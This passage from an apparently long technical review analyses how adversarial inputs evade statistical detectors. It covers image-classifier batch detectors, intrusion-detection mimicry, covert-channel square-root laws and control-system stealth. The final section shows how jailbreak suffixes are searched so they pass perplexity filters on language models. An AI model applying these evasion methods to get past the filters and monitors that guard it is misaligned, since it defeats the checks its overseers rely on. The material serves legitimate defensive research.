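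The result holds for other networks, with the partial exception of VGG-16, an older convolutional design. On CIFAR-10, SAMMD detected 28% of batches of 300 when the classifier was a VGG-16 and 1% when it was a MobileNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, it never detected more than 2% of batches.

To test whether the attack had merely learned to satisfy the MMD formula, Kaya and colleagues replaced MMD with a classifier. They trained it on 300 images to distinguish natural from adversarial features, then checked whether it did better than chance on 300 others. This test detected at most 6% of the batches at any layer, about the same as MMD's 7%. The match is therefore not just an artefact of the MMD formula, but a classifier with so little training data can find only fairly obvious differences. Hosseini and colleagues trained on far more examples and could recognise most of their own imitation attacks individually.

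Kaya and colleagues also ran detectors that check one input at a time on the images. The kernel density detector did hardly better than chance, while the noise test of Roth and colleagues kept some of its accuracy.

Matching is even easier when the attacker does not have to change a label. In one experiment, a drift detector monitoring a stream of aircraft photographs detected every switch from Boeing 737s to Boeing 747s. After Kaya and colleagues altered the photographs of 747s to match the features of 737s, it detected none of the switches, even with 300 photographs. The attack hid simulated snow from a drift detector equally well.

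### Why inputs that pass singly can fail together

An older attack makes each adversarial image copy the features of one natural image. It picks a guide image x_g from the target class and minimises

‖ F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x_g) ‖²

where F_i gives the features in layer i. Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea, applied to the logits, against the noise test. If every adversarial image imitates a genuine one, the whole set might be expected to look genuine too.

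Kaya and colleagues aimed this feature-matching attack at one layer at a time, and then at all of them together. At least 98% of the images received their target labels, but for every version of the attack, at least one layer's detector flagged every batch of 100 images. Averaged over the layers, the detection rate was between 75% and 94%.

This is partly because small errors add up over a batch. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over natural images, and imperfect copying leaves the adversarial images with a mean of 0.5. A detector that flags any value above 1.64 has a false positive rate of 5% and catches only about 13% of the adversarial images. But the average of 100 values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same shift is five standard deviations. A test on the average catches more than 99.9% of adversarial batches at the same false positive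 rate.

The copying was poor in the early layers, where small changes to the pixels have less effect. The targeted layer's detector still caught 40% of batches when the attack targeted the second layer, and all of them when it targeted the eleventh. Its detection rate fell to zero only when the attack targeted the fourteenth or seventeenth layer.

A single guide image also cannot work for every layer, because an image that is close to the input at one layer, and so easy to imitate there, may be far from it at another. Kaya and colleagues ranked photographs of horses by their distance from a photograph of a ship at each layer. The rankings at the second and fifth layers had a correlation of 0.77, but those at the second and fourteenth had a correlation of only 0.16.

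The statistical indistinguishability attack avoids this because it never assigns a guide to an image. In one example, it altered a picture of a candle so that the network labelled it a bow tie. The nearest natural image was an orange at the seventh layer, a lampshade at the twelfth and a bow tie only at the seventeenth. The altered picture's features were ordinary at each layer, although no single natural image had all of them.

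### Larger batches and less knowledge

More data helps the defender. With 1,000 test images, SAMMD detected 78% of the attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier at a false positive rate of 4%, while the best single-layer detector reached 27%. The adversarial set therefore still differed from the natural one, as the theory says it must. But SAMMD also needs images to tune its kernel, so it used 2,000 adversarial images in total. At the attack's 97% success rate, about 1,940 of those would already have fooled the classifier.

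Lacking access to the network hurts the attacker much more. Kaya and colleagues produced images on one ResNet-50 and sent them to another. Only 46% of the images worked, and the most sensitive layer of the second network caught 84% of batches of 100. For other pairs of networks, the detection rate was between 89% and 99%.

These numbers somewhat overstate the defence's performance because they come from whichever layer did best. The average layer in the second ResNet-50 detected only 20% of batches, and a defender who flags a batch whenever any layer detects an attack also gets every layer's false alarms. But the attack matches the features of a particular network, and a network with different weights computes different features. Even so, images from an ordinary attack were easier to detect, and every batch of 50 was caught.

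The attack was also less effective against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. With the usual budget, only 42% of the images received their target labels, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased the success rate to 82% and the detection rate to 46%. An attacker would probably be caught before long at those detection rates, but an ordinary attack with the same 42% success rate was detected every time.

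### Measuring spread instead of position

*USAD*, published in June 2026, argues that MMD is a poor choice of statistic for small batches. When ordinary projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255 was used to attack a ResNet-18, SAMMD caught 83% of batches of 50 but only 29% of batches of 10.

The reason that *USAD* gives is that MMD mainly registers where a distribution is centred, and much less how widely it spreads. A short calculation makes this plausible. If the bandwidth b is large compared with the distances between inputs, the Gaussian kernel is roughly

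k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / b²

Putting this into the formula for MMD makes the terms for the spread of the two distributions cancel, leaving

MMD² ≈ 2 · ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / b²

where μ_P and μ_Q are the two means. A batch with the right centre and the wrong spread gives a value near zero. The exact formula does respond to spread, but weakly, and a weak signal is easily lost among the fluctuations of a small sample.

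The first of the two new statistics, the variance discrepancy, measures spread directly. For natural inputs, let

V_P = E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x₁, x₂)]

computed on the network's features. This is the similarity of an input to itself minus its average similarity to another input, so it is small for a tight cluster and large for a scattered one. Under the same approximation it is proportional to the total variance of the features. The statistic is (V_P − V_Q)², which grows whether the batch is too scattered or too concentrated.

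The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how the network reacts to noise. The detector makes 200 copies of each input, adds faint random noise to each copy, computes the copies' features, and records in a covariance matrix how those features vary together. It then applies the MMD formula to the matrices from the natural inputs and those from the batch. Like dropout and the noise test, this statistic relies on adversarial inputs lying close to a decision boundary.

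In a toy classifier with two input values, the two statistics responded to different changes in the inputs. Scattering the inputs more widely raised the first statistic from 0.0035 to 0.218 and left the second at zero. Moving the inputs closer to the decision boundary raised the second from zero to 1.6 and left the first unchanged.

USAD, the full detector, combines both statistics, with weights that account for their covariance on natural data. It detected every batch of 10 inputs from the ordinary attack. Its theory guarantees that detection approaches 100% in large batches if either statistic truly differs between natural and adversarial inputs. This guarantee is narrower than MMD's, because an attacker who equalises both statistics can shift the features' mean without USAD detecting it.

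*USAD* acknowledges this and suggests adding MMD as a third statistic. Adding it lowered detection from 77% to 61% at the smallest perturbation budget, because an uninformative statistic adds noise to the combined score. The designer of a small-batch test therefore has to guess which properties an attacker will leave unmatched.

### How strong was the attack on USAD?

The table gives the share of adversarial batches detected in *USAD*'s tests on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255 and a 5% false positive rate. The adaptive attack in each row maximises the classification loss minus that row's statistic.

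| Test statistic | Ordinary attack, 10 inputs | Adaptive attack, 10 inputs | Ordinary attack, 50 inputs | Adaptive attack, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Both combined (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The excellent result in the bottom row was measured against a weak attack. The attack took only five steps, each a fifth of the budget, so a pixel could change by the full budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Such a pixel could not reverse a step that helped fool the classifier but made the attack easier to detect. Kaya and colleagues used 200 steps.

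The attack also gave the statistic a fixed weight of 1. The variance discrepancy cannot exceed 1 for a whole batch, while the combined statistic is rescaled by its variation on natural data and can be far larger, so one weight is unlikely to suit both. Kaya and colleagues searched for a weight between 0 and 128, and the choice accounted for the difference between 20% and 6% detection.

In the table, the attack on the variance discrepancy alone cut that statistic's detection rate to 18.6% with 10 inputs. If the attacker sent those same images to the combined detector, it would have to catch them mainly through the covariance discrepancy, which detected fewer than half of ordinary batches of that size. Unless suppressing one statistic sharply raises the other, the combined detector's detection rate on these images should be lower than the 81.8% it achieved against the attack supposedly tailored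 to it.

A second adaptive test in *USAD* is more informative. It runs the Carlini-Wagner attack for 200 steps with a term for evading the detector. USAD caught 44.8% of batches of 50, down from 100%. The attack changed the images by an average L2 distance of only 0.072, whereas an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image. The attack also used fixed weights.

Some of that drop may not be due to evasion, because USAD has trouble detecting small changes in any case. It caught only 53% of batches from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack with a budget of 1/255. *USAD* also gives no success rates for its adaptive attacks, so readers can't tell how much success the attacker gave up to avoid detection. Still, the second test shows that the perfect score at 50 inputs does not hold against a more patient attacker.

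A convincing test would apply the method of Kaya and colleagues to both new statistics, with many steps and a search over the weights. Attacking the covariance discrepancy would take a lot of computing time, since each step needs the features of up to 200 noisy copies of every image, but this doesn't rule out the attack in principle.

### Hiding among natural inputs

Most of these experiments use batches that are either entirely adversarial or entirely natural. But an attacker who shares a service with ordinary users can make a batch look natural by sending only a few of its inputs.

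*USAD* measured the effect with an ordinary attack and batches of 50. The detector flagged 90% of batches when 40% of the inputs were adversarial, and 35% when 20% were. At 20%, SAMMD's detection rate fell to its false positive rate. The variance discrepancy alone still caught 78% of batches, so combining the statistics lowered the detection rate in this case.

Larger batches recover some of the lost detection rate. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and one adversarial input in ten, USAD's detection rate rose from 65% for batches of 50 to 96% for batches of 1,000. When only one input in a hundred was adversarial, the rate stayed below 10% at every batch size, close to the false positive rate.

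Dilution works because the difference between the batch and natural traffic shrinks in proportion to the adversarial share, while random fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the sample size. If the attacker halves the share, the defender therefore needs about four times as much data. The reference set has to grow too, because the effective sample size for n reference inputs and m batch inputs is nm/(n + m), which never exceeds n. The experiment used 100 reference images, so increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raised the effective sample size only from 33 to 91.

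A larger reference set makes the test more sensitive, so it also reacts more to harmless changes in the traffic. *USAD* tried its two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of natural photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. With thresholds meant for 5% false positives, they flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. When the thresholds were raised until only 1% of these batches were flagged, the statistics still detected more than 99% of ordinary attacks, but the attack batches were entirely adversarial and had not been designed to evade detection.

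## How much attack strength is lost by looking natural

An attacker who has to pass a detector usually gives something up, and the loss can take several forms:

- Distortion: how much further an input has to move to fool the model and also pass the detector.
- Success at a fixed budget: how many fewer attempts work when passing the detector is also required.
- Computation: how much longer each adversarial input takes to produce.
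- Transfer: how much less often an attack built on a substitute works against a model that the attacker has never seen.
- Exposure: how few inputs the attacker can send before the defender is likely to notice.

Looking natural to a detector can require more distortion without lowering an attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget allows an L2 distance several times larger than a minimum-distortion attack needs. The two distances are not interchangeable, but the gap suggests that the required distortion could grow severalfold before the success rate fell. This may be why attacks on the same detector had very different success rates at a budget of 0.01 and nearly all reached 100% at 0.031. A success rate near 100% therefore shows that the required distortion fit within the budget, but not how large it was.

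Attacks on image classifiers have needed little computation. The running time of Kaya and colleagues' batch attack grows linearly with the number of layers and the number of features, but with the square of the number of images matched at once. Even so, generating 1,000 adversarial images for a Tiny-ImageNet classifier took half an hour on one ordinary graphics card, or less than two seconds per image.

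It is harder to tell from Kaya and colleagues' results how much matching reduces transfer. When they sent images to unfamiliar networks, they compared their attack with an ordinary one whose budget they had adjusted to give a similar success rate. The comparison shows that matching still helps the attacker there, but the adjustment hides how many successes are lost.

An attacker whose only goal is to look natural can succeed with small changes to an image. Kaya and colleagues also attacked ReAct, a detector of images unlike a classifier's training data, by altering photographs of house numbers to resemble CIFAR-10 images. They used a budget of 0.01, a third of their usual one. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the house-number images, ReAct wrongly flagged 19% of natural images before the attack and 95% after it, which is no better than chance. The attack strength lost by evading a detector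 therefore depends less on the detector alone than on how much evasion conflicts with the attacker's other goal.

### The angle between two goals

This conflict is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. With no detector, the shortest perturbation δ that changes the score w·x + b by m is parallel to w and has length m/‖w‖.

Now suppose that a detector computes u·x and the attacker must leave this number exactly as it was, so that u·δ = 0. The best remaining direction is the one that orthogonal gradient descent uses, w with its component along u removed. This vector has length ‖w‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and u. The same change in the classifier's score now takes a perturbation of length

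m / ( ‖w‖ sin θ )

so the detector multiplies the distortion by 1/sin θ.

| Angle between w and u | Distortion compared with no detector |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 30° | 2 |
| 10° | 5.8 |
| 0° | no attack possible |

An attack loses little strength by looking natural at most angles between the detector's direction and the classifier's. The loss rises steeply only when the two directions nearly coincide. At zero degrees, the detector's statistic is the classifier's score. No usable detector can have this statistic, because it has to accept natural inputs of every class.

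These factors hold for L2 distances. Under an L∞ budget, the factor is ‖w‖₁ divided by the smallest value of ‖w − λu‖₁ over all numbers λ, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. As with L2, no attack strength is lost when no multiple of u approximates w better than zero does, and no attack is possible when u is a multiple of w.

Most detectors are more lenient than this calculation assumes, because they only flag a statistic that rises past a threshold. If moving along w lowers the statistic, the attacker pays nothing. If it raises the statistic, the attacker can use whatever room the threshold leaves. Let w and u have length 1 and let t be the rise that the detector tolerates. If the ordinary attack would raise the statistic by more than t, the shortest perturbation that works has length

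√( m² + ( (m cos θ − t) / sin θ )² )

At 30 degrees with m = 1, the ordinary attack raises the statistic by 0.87. Avoiding any rise doubles the distortion, but if the detector tolerates half of the ordinary rise, the distortion increases by only 32%.

### Many constraints at once

A defender might hope to raise the price by measuring many things. Suppose that the detector freezes k directions, chosen at random, in an input with d values. Each random direction accounts on average for 1/d of the squared length of w, so k of them account for k/d. The attacker keeps the remaining 1 − k/d, and the distortion grows by a factor of about

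1 / √(1 − k/d)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 100 random constraints add only 1.7% to the distortion. Adding 41% would take 1,536 constraints, half the number of values.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a closely related result for affine classifiers, the kind just described. If the attacker is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the smallest successful perturbation grows by a factor of about √(d/m), which is the same formula with m = d − k. An attacker left with 1% of the dimensions needs about ten times the distortion. The paper notes that a change of that size might still be imperceptible in complex visual tasks.

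The steganalysis detector used 686 features, or 34,671 in its richer version. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each feature acted as one random linear constraint, then by the formula the simple version would add 0.2% to the distortion and the richer one 14%.

The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption that features are random. Designers choose features that adversarial perturbations disturb, so the forbidden directions are likely to contain more of w than random directions would. The number of features in a detector is therefore a poor guide to its strength. A single constraint 10 degrees from w increases the perturbation the attacker needs by far more than 1,000 random constraints, which would increase it by 22% on a CIFAR-10 image.

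### What nonlinear detectors change

In a neural network, both w and u are gradients, and they change as the input changes. The angle between them at the starting image therefore gives the extra distortion needed for only the first small step. For one of Yun and colleagues' two scores, that step would need almost no extra distortion, but the median cosine on successful attacks is −0.76, which means 54% more distortion by the linear formula.

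A surface on which the detector's score stays constant may curve towards the decision boundary, which shortens the attacker's path, or away from it, which lengthens the path. An attacker who doesn't mind which error the model makes also has some choice of direction. With ten labels, there are nine wrong ones, each with its own gradient, and the attacker can pick the one with the most favourable angle.

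Measured distortions can be converted back into angles. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's distortion rose by a factor of 1.86 against the density detector and 1.13 against a separate detection network, as if the angles had been 33 and 63 degrees. These figures describe the attacks' results, not properties of the detectors. A successful attack shows that no larger distortion is needed, but a better search might find a working input with less distortion.

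### Hiding an attack by adding to it

Images have a fixed size, so an attacker who wants to restore their statistics has to alter pixels. With a stream of events or bytes, the attacker can also add material, which makes the attack longer. Researchers in intrusion detection studied this problem well before anyone applied it to neural networks, and Kaya and colleagues present their own attack as an analogue of that work.

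Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined a detector that watches the system calls of a program, which are its requests to the operating system. The detector records every short run of calls that occurs in normal use and treats unfamiliar runs as suspicious. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm and M the set that achieve the attacker's purpose. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

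A ∩ M ≠ ∅

For this detector, both sets have a simple enough structure that a program can check whether they overlap. Wagner and Soto's program took under a second and initially found no overlap for the published attack they had chosen, because three of the attack's calls could not be reached without leaving normal behaviour. The researchers dropped those calls, settled for a different harmful result and tried again. The program then found a sequence containing the eight calls they needed and 127 others that served only to make it look normal.

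The attack became about 17 times as long and lost some of its flexibility. But the detector did not penalize length, and the final sequence contained no unfamiliar runs, so a lower alarm threshold would not have caught it. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the record of normal behaviour but did not build a complete working attack around it.

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, calculated the necessary growth for detectors that compare how often each byte value occurs in network traffic. Suppose that an attack contains n symbols, that symbol i makes up a share f_i of them, and that its normal share is g_i. The attacker can add symbols but cannot remove any. If the final length is N, a perfect match requires N·g_i copies of symbol i, and the attack already contains n·f_i. So N·g_i must be at least n·f_i for every symbol, which gives

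N ≥ n · max_i ( f_i / g_i )

If one symbol appears 25 times in an attack of 100 symbols but normally makes up 10% of traffic, the ratio is 2.5. Those 25 copies can be 10% of the total only if the total is 250, so the attacker has to add 150 other symbols. The bound is exact, apart from rounding, because the attacker can always fill the remaining places with whichever symbols are still too rare.

If a symbol never occurs in normal traffic, its ratio is infinite, so no amount of padding produces a match. The attacker then has to express the same content in other symbols. A tolerant detector also reduces the padding needed. If it accepts a share of up to 15% for the overused symbol, the attack in the example needs a length of only 167.

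Fogla and colleagues count an abnormally large attack as a warning sign for defenders, so their attack spread its content over several packets of ordinary size. Against a detector of single-byte frequencies, it needed 5 packets of 418 bytes when the false positive rate was 1 in 10,000, and 17 when the rate was 1 in 10. The defender would have had to accept a thousand times as many false alarms to make the attack a little over three times as long.

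Matching more detailed statistics is harder in principle. Fogla and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to find a one-for-one replacement of symbols that leaves only neighbouring pairs seen in normal traffic, so no known method solves every case quickly. In their experiments this difficulty gave the defender little protection, because a fast approximate method worked well enough. Natural traffic also varied more in its pairs than in its single bytes, which forced the defender to set a looser threshold. They judged the pair detector only marginally more effective than the single-byte detector. A proof that the worst case is hard is therefore poor evidence that evasion is hard, and the same is true of searches over the words of a text.

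An attacker can also pad a set of inputs with whole harmless ones. If some trait appears in 40% of the attacker's inputs and 2% of natural ones, adding 19 harmless inputs without the trait for every original input lowers its share to 2%. This takes time and perhaps money, but it doesn't distort the original inputs.

### How long an imperfect match stays hidden

An attacker can often match the statistics of natural inputs closely but not perfectly. Each input then gives the defender a little evidence, which limits how many inputs the attacker can safely send.

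Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, set out the mathematics for a sender who hides a radio signal in background noise. It applies to any detector. Let P be the distribution of what the defender observes from a natural input, and Q its distribution for an adversarial one. The total variation distance V(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The detector flags the input" is one such event, so for every possible detector

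detection rate − false positive rate ≤ V(P, Q)

Total variation is awkward to calculate for many inputs together, so the next step replaces it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = E_P[ ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) ]

which is the average evidence, measured as a logarithm of the odds, that one natural input provides against its being adversarial. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

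V ≤ √(D/2)

For independent inputs the evidence adds up, so n inputs have a divergence of nD. Putting these facts together gives

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ √(nD/2)

where both rates now refer to the whole set of n inputs.

Suppose D is 0.0002, the divergence between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 0.02 standard deviations apart. The table compares the general bound with the detection rate of the best possible test for this shift, both at 5% false positives.

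| Number of inputs | Upper bound for any such D | Best test for the shifted bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 64% |

The bound overstates how well the defender can detect attacks, and at 10,000 inputs it no longer limits the detection rate. But it guarantees that if an attacker can keep D to 0.0002 and needs only 100 inputs, no test of the observed statistic will catch more than 15% of such attempts.

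The attacker's guarantee covers only what the defender observes. If a model errs on 5% of natural inputs and on all adversarial ones, this difference in error rates means that the total variation distance between the distributions of full inputs is at least 0.95, so their divergence is at least 1.8. The defender cannot test for errors without knowing the right answers, but the guarantee no longer holds once the defender finds a better statistic.

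The inequality can also be used to calculate a minimum divergence from a detection rate. A test that used 2,000 adversarial images in total detected Kaya and colleagues' attack 78% of the time, with a 4% false positive rate. If those images had been independent, D would have to be at least 0.00055 per image. They were not quite independent, because the attack optimises 250 images together, so the figure only roughly indicates how close the match was.

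### The square-root law

D shrinks faster than the deviation does, which favours small, repeated attacks. For the two bell curves, a shift of μ standard deviations gives D = μ²/2, so halving the shift divides D by four. To keep nD constant as n grows, the attacker has to shrink the deviation in proportion to 1/√n. The total deviation over n inputs then grows in proportion to n · 1/√n = √n.

Bash and colleagues proved a result of this form for the hidden radio signal. If the sender and receiver share a secret and know a minimum level for the observer's noise, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel while keeping the observer's test close to guesswork. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either the observer will almost surely detect the signal or the receiver will be unable to decode the message reliably.

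The same rule is known in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images and other files. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapts results about many files to a single one and argues that, under the right conditions, its safe capacity is proportional to the square root of its size. When the sender can choose which pixels to change, a logarithmic factor is added. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) gives the total as

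payload = k · √N · log N

for an image of N pixels, where k is a constant. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has four times as many pixels as one of 512 by 512 but can hide only 2.2 times as much at equal security. The study adds that the law is not usable as it stands, because content matters too: a uniform image hides changes much less well than a heavily textured one.

The same law applies to an attacker who hides among ordinary users, because the divergence between mixed and natural traffic is roughly proportional to the square of the adversarial share. If a share of 1% gives a divergence of 0.0002, the attacker can send 10 adversarial inputs among 1,000, and the chance of detection is at most 37%. In 100,000 inputs, the share has to fall to 0.1% to keep the same bound, which allows 100 adversarial inputs, or ten times as many in a hundred times the traffic.

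This calculation assumes that natural inputs sometimes produce the same values of the statistic as adversarial ones. If an adversarial input produces a value that no natural input does, a single such input is enough to reveal the attack.

The square-root law also assumes that the match with natural data is imperfect, and researchers have disagreed about how often that is so. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because under other models of steganography the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to n. It attributes the difference to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* accepts that a perfectly secure method has linear capacity, but considers such methods unlikely for complex media because neither side knows the exact distribution of natural files.

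*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) gives a condition for the square-root law in channels with a finite set of symbols, one of which stands for silence. The law holds if the output that silence produces is not a mixture of the outputs that the other symbols produce. If it is such a mixture, a sender can use the other symbols in the right proportions, and an observer sees exactly what silence would have produced.

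The attack that left the late principal components of each MNIST image unchanged reproduced the detector's statistic exactly, so D was zero and the attacker could have sent any number of images. An attacker who instead estimates the natural distribution from a sample will always be slightly wrong, so the square-root law applies. The defender's estimate is also slightly wrong, which weakens the test further.

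### Stealth in control systems

Control engineers have worked out the full tradeoff between damage and detectability for one kind of linear system with random noise. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) consider a controller that steers a machine or process over a network while an attacker replaces its commands. The controller predicts each measurement with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy readings, and may run any test on the measurements it receives.

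Stealth can be defined without reference to a particular detector. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector can make its false alarm probability fall faster than e^(−εk) as the number of time steps k grows, while keeping its chance of missing the attack below some fixed level under 100%. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) For well-behaved measurement sequences, this is equivalent to a divergence of at most ε per time step. With ε at 0.0002, a defender needs roughly 35,000 steps to bring the false alarm probability down to 1 in 1,000.

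Bai and colleagues measure damage as the increase in the controller's squared prediction error, scaled by how large that error normally is. For a system with N measured outputs, they prove that

extra error ≤ N · ( r(ε/N) − 1 ),  where r(x) = 2x + 1 + ln r(x)

and r is the solution that is at least 1. When ε is zero, r is 1 and the extra error is zero, so a perfectly stealthy attacker does no damage of this kind. For small ε and a single output, the bound is close to 2√ε. A divergence of 0.0002 allows an extra error of 0.029, and a hundred times as much divergence allows 0.31, about eleven times the damage. For large ε the relation becomes linear.

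The bound is exact for systems whose commands can produce any pattern of outputs. In these systems, the best attack adds random noise shaped so that the controller's prediction errors grow but keep their usual form. The attacker must know the system and the legitimate commands, but Bai and colleagues show that also observing the system's state would not help.

The square-root law follows from this result. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for n steps has to keep ε to about 1/n, so the damage is about 1/√n per step and grows as √n in total.

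The result is far more favourable to defenders than any in image classification, because the detector measures the harm itself. The attacker tries to make the measurements differ from the controller's predictions, and the detector tracks those same differences, so changes that increase the harm also increase the detector's statistic. In image classification, the harm is a wrong label, and the statistic measures something else.

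## Perplexity filters on text

Perplexity filters, the most common statistical detectors for text, seemed at first much harder to evade than detectors for images, because text gives an attacker much less freedom. An attacker can adjust an image's thousands of pixel values by amounts as small as necessary, but can only replace, add or remove a text's tokens (words or pieces of words).

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns the probabilities p_1, …, p_n of n tokens into a single number:

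perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/5. Their product is 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. Replacing the third token with one that has a probability of 1/10,000 raises the perplexity to about 25 if the other probabilities stay the same.

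The basic filter flags an input if the perplexity of the whole text exceeds a threshold. A short burst of gibberish can go undetected in a long text. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 35. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, observed this dilution with false medical documents. A whole-text filter stopped working when they padded the documents with genuine prose, but it caught every document when they shuffled the words of the padding.

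A windowed filter prevents dilution by splitting the text into short windows, often of ten tokens, and flagging the text if any window exceeds the threshold. In the example, two windows would score around 5,000. However, a long text has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each ordinary window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter flags about 1% of harmless texts with ten windows and nearly 10% of those with a hundred.

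### Why text is costly to search

For an image, the gradient shows which small change to each pixel would help the attack. For text, it shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the attacker has to replace the whole token, and the gradient often mispredicts the effect of such a large change. Search programs therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, if at all, and then run the model on many candidates to see which ones help. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that existing attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks in computer vision.

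The attacker also has fewer things to change. A typical adversarial suffix has 20 tokens, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a single constraint can restrict the attacker much more on text than on images. Fluent suffixes are still plentiful. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens. If about 20 tokens are plausible at each position, some 10^26 of those strings are fluent. That is far more than any program could try, and it is hard to find one that also fools the model.

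Text gives the attacker more freedom in one respect. Nobody compares a prompt with an original, so there is no natural perturbation budget, and the model's maximum input length is rarely a practical limit. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead.

### The penalty experiment of 2023

Jain and colleagues ran the first careful test of perplexity filters against informed attackers. They used a gradient-guided search to produce jailbreak suffixes for harmful requests. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard collection of harmful requests, so all of those requests passed when they had no suffix.

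Without a filter, the suffixes worked on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco, two openly available chat models. For each of the five models tested, the basic filter let through at most 1% of the requests with suffixes, and the windowed filter let through none.

Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and added a penalty term for perplexity:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · perplexity loss

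With the weight α at 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Larger weights made the suffix more fluent but less effective, and the attack's success rate fell below that of the same requests with no suffix.

Suffix length mattered too. These results are for attacks with α at 0.1:

| Tokens in the suffix | Attack success rate | Share that passed the windowed filter |
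|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% |
| 20 | 32% | 17% |

The two rates were measured separately, so the table does not show how often an attack both worked and passed the filter. For ten-token suffixes, this happened at most 32% of the time, and would have happened about 17% of the time if success and passing were independent.

The filters also caused many false alarms. On average, the basic filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one flagged 8.9%, with a high of 16% for Guanaco. This is probably because the harmful requests used to set the threshold were more uniform than people's usual instructions. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse one harmless query in ten and suggested that a flag should lead to further checks instead.

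They concluded that the filter worked even against a fully informed attacker, but only "with currently available optimizers", and left open whether better optimizers would change the result.

### Treating the filter as a hard limit

Two years later, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, argued that the weak attacks of 2023 had created a false sense of security. Their own filter uses a much simpler language model, which looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens:

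P(b after a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

They counted the pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, and added one to each count so that no pair had zero probability. Computing a score then takes only a table lookup, without a neural network.

The filter checks every window of eight tokens and flags a text if any window has a perplexity above 38,276. This threshold is very lenient and passes 99.9% of ordinary text. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give every text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the threshold. Even so, the filter reduced the success rate of the two attacks that produce gibberish to almost zero when they had not been adapted to it.

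Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks by dropping the penalty term. A search over tokens has to try candidates anyway, so it can discard any that the filter would flag and choose among the rest by the attack's loss alone. This needs no weight α and no gradient from the filter. Discrete tokens make gradients less useful, but they help the attacker here. An attack on images changes all the pixels at once, so it cannot simply discard the changes that a detector would flag.

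The table gives average success rates over ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The last column counts only attacks that also pass the filter.

| How the attack finds its text | Success without a filter | Success after adapting to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search over tokens | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient-guided search over tokens | 28% | 24% |
| Genetic algorithm | 22% | 19% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 13% | 13% |
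| Step-by-step choice of likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

The methods in the last three rows, which were designed to produce fluent text, lost little or nothing to the filter but were weak even without it. Both methods that normally produce gibberish still did better after adapting to the filter. The filter's effect also varied between models: random search's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

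Boreiko and colleagues also attacked a windowed filter like the one Jain and colleagues used, in which the target model itself computes the perplexity. They tested 50 requests on Llama 2 7B and again set the threshold to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Median computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| Windowed, pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 |
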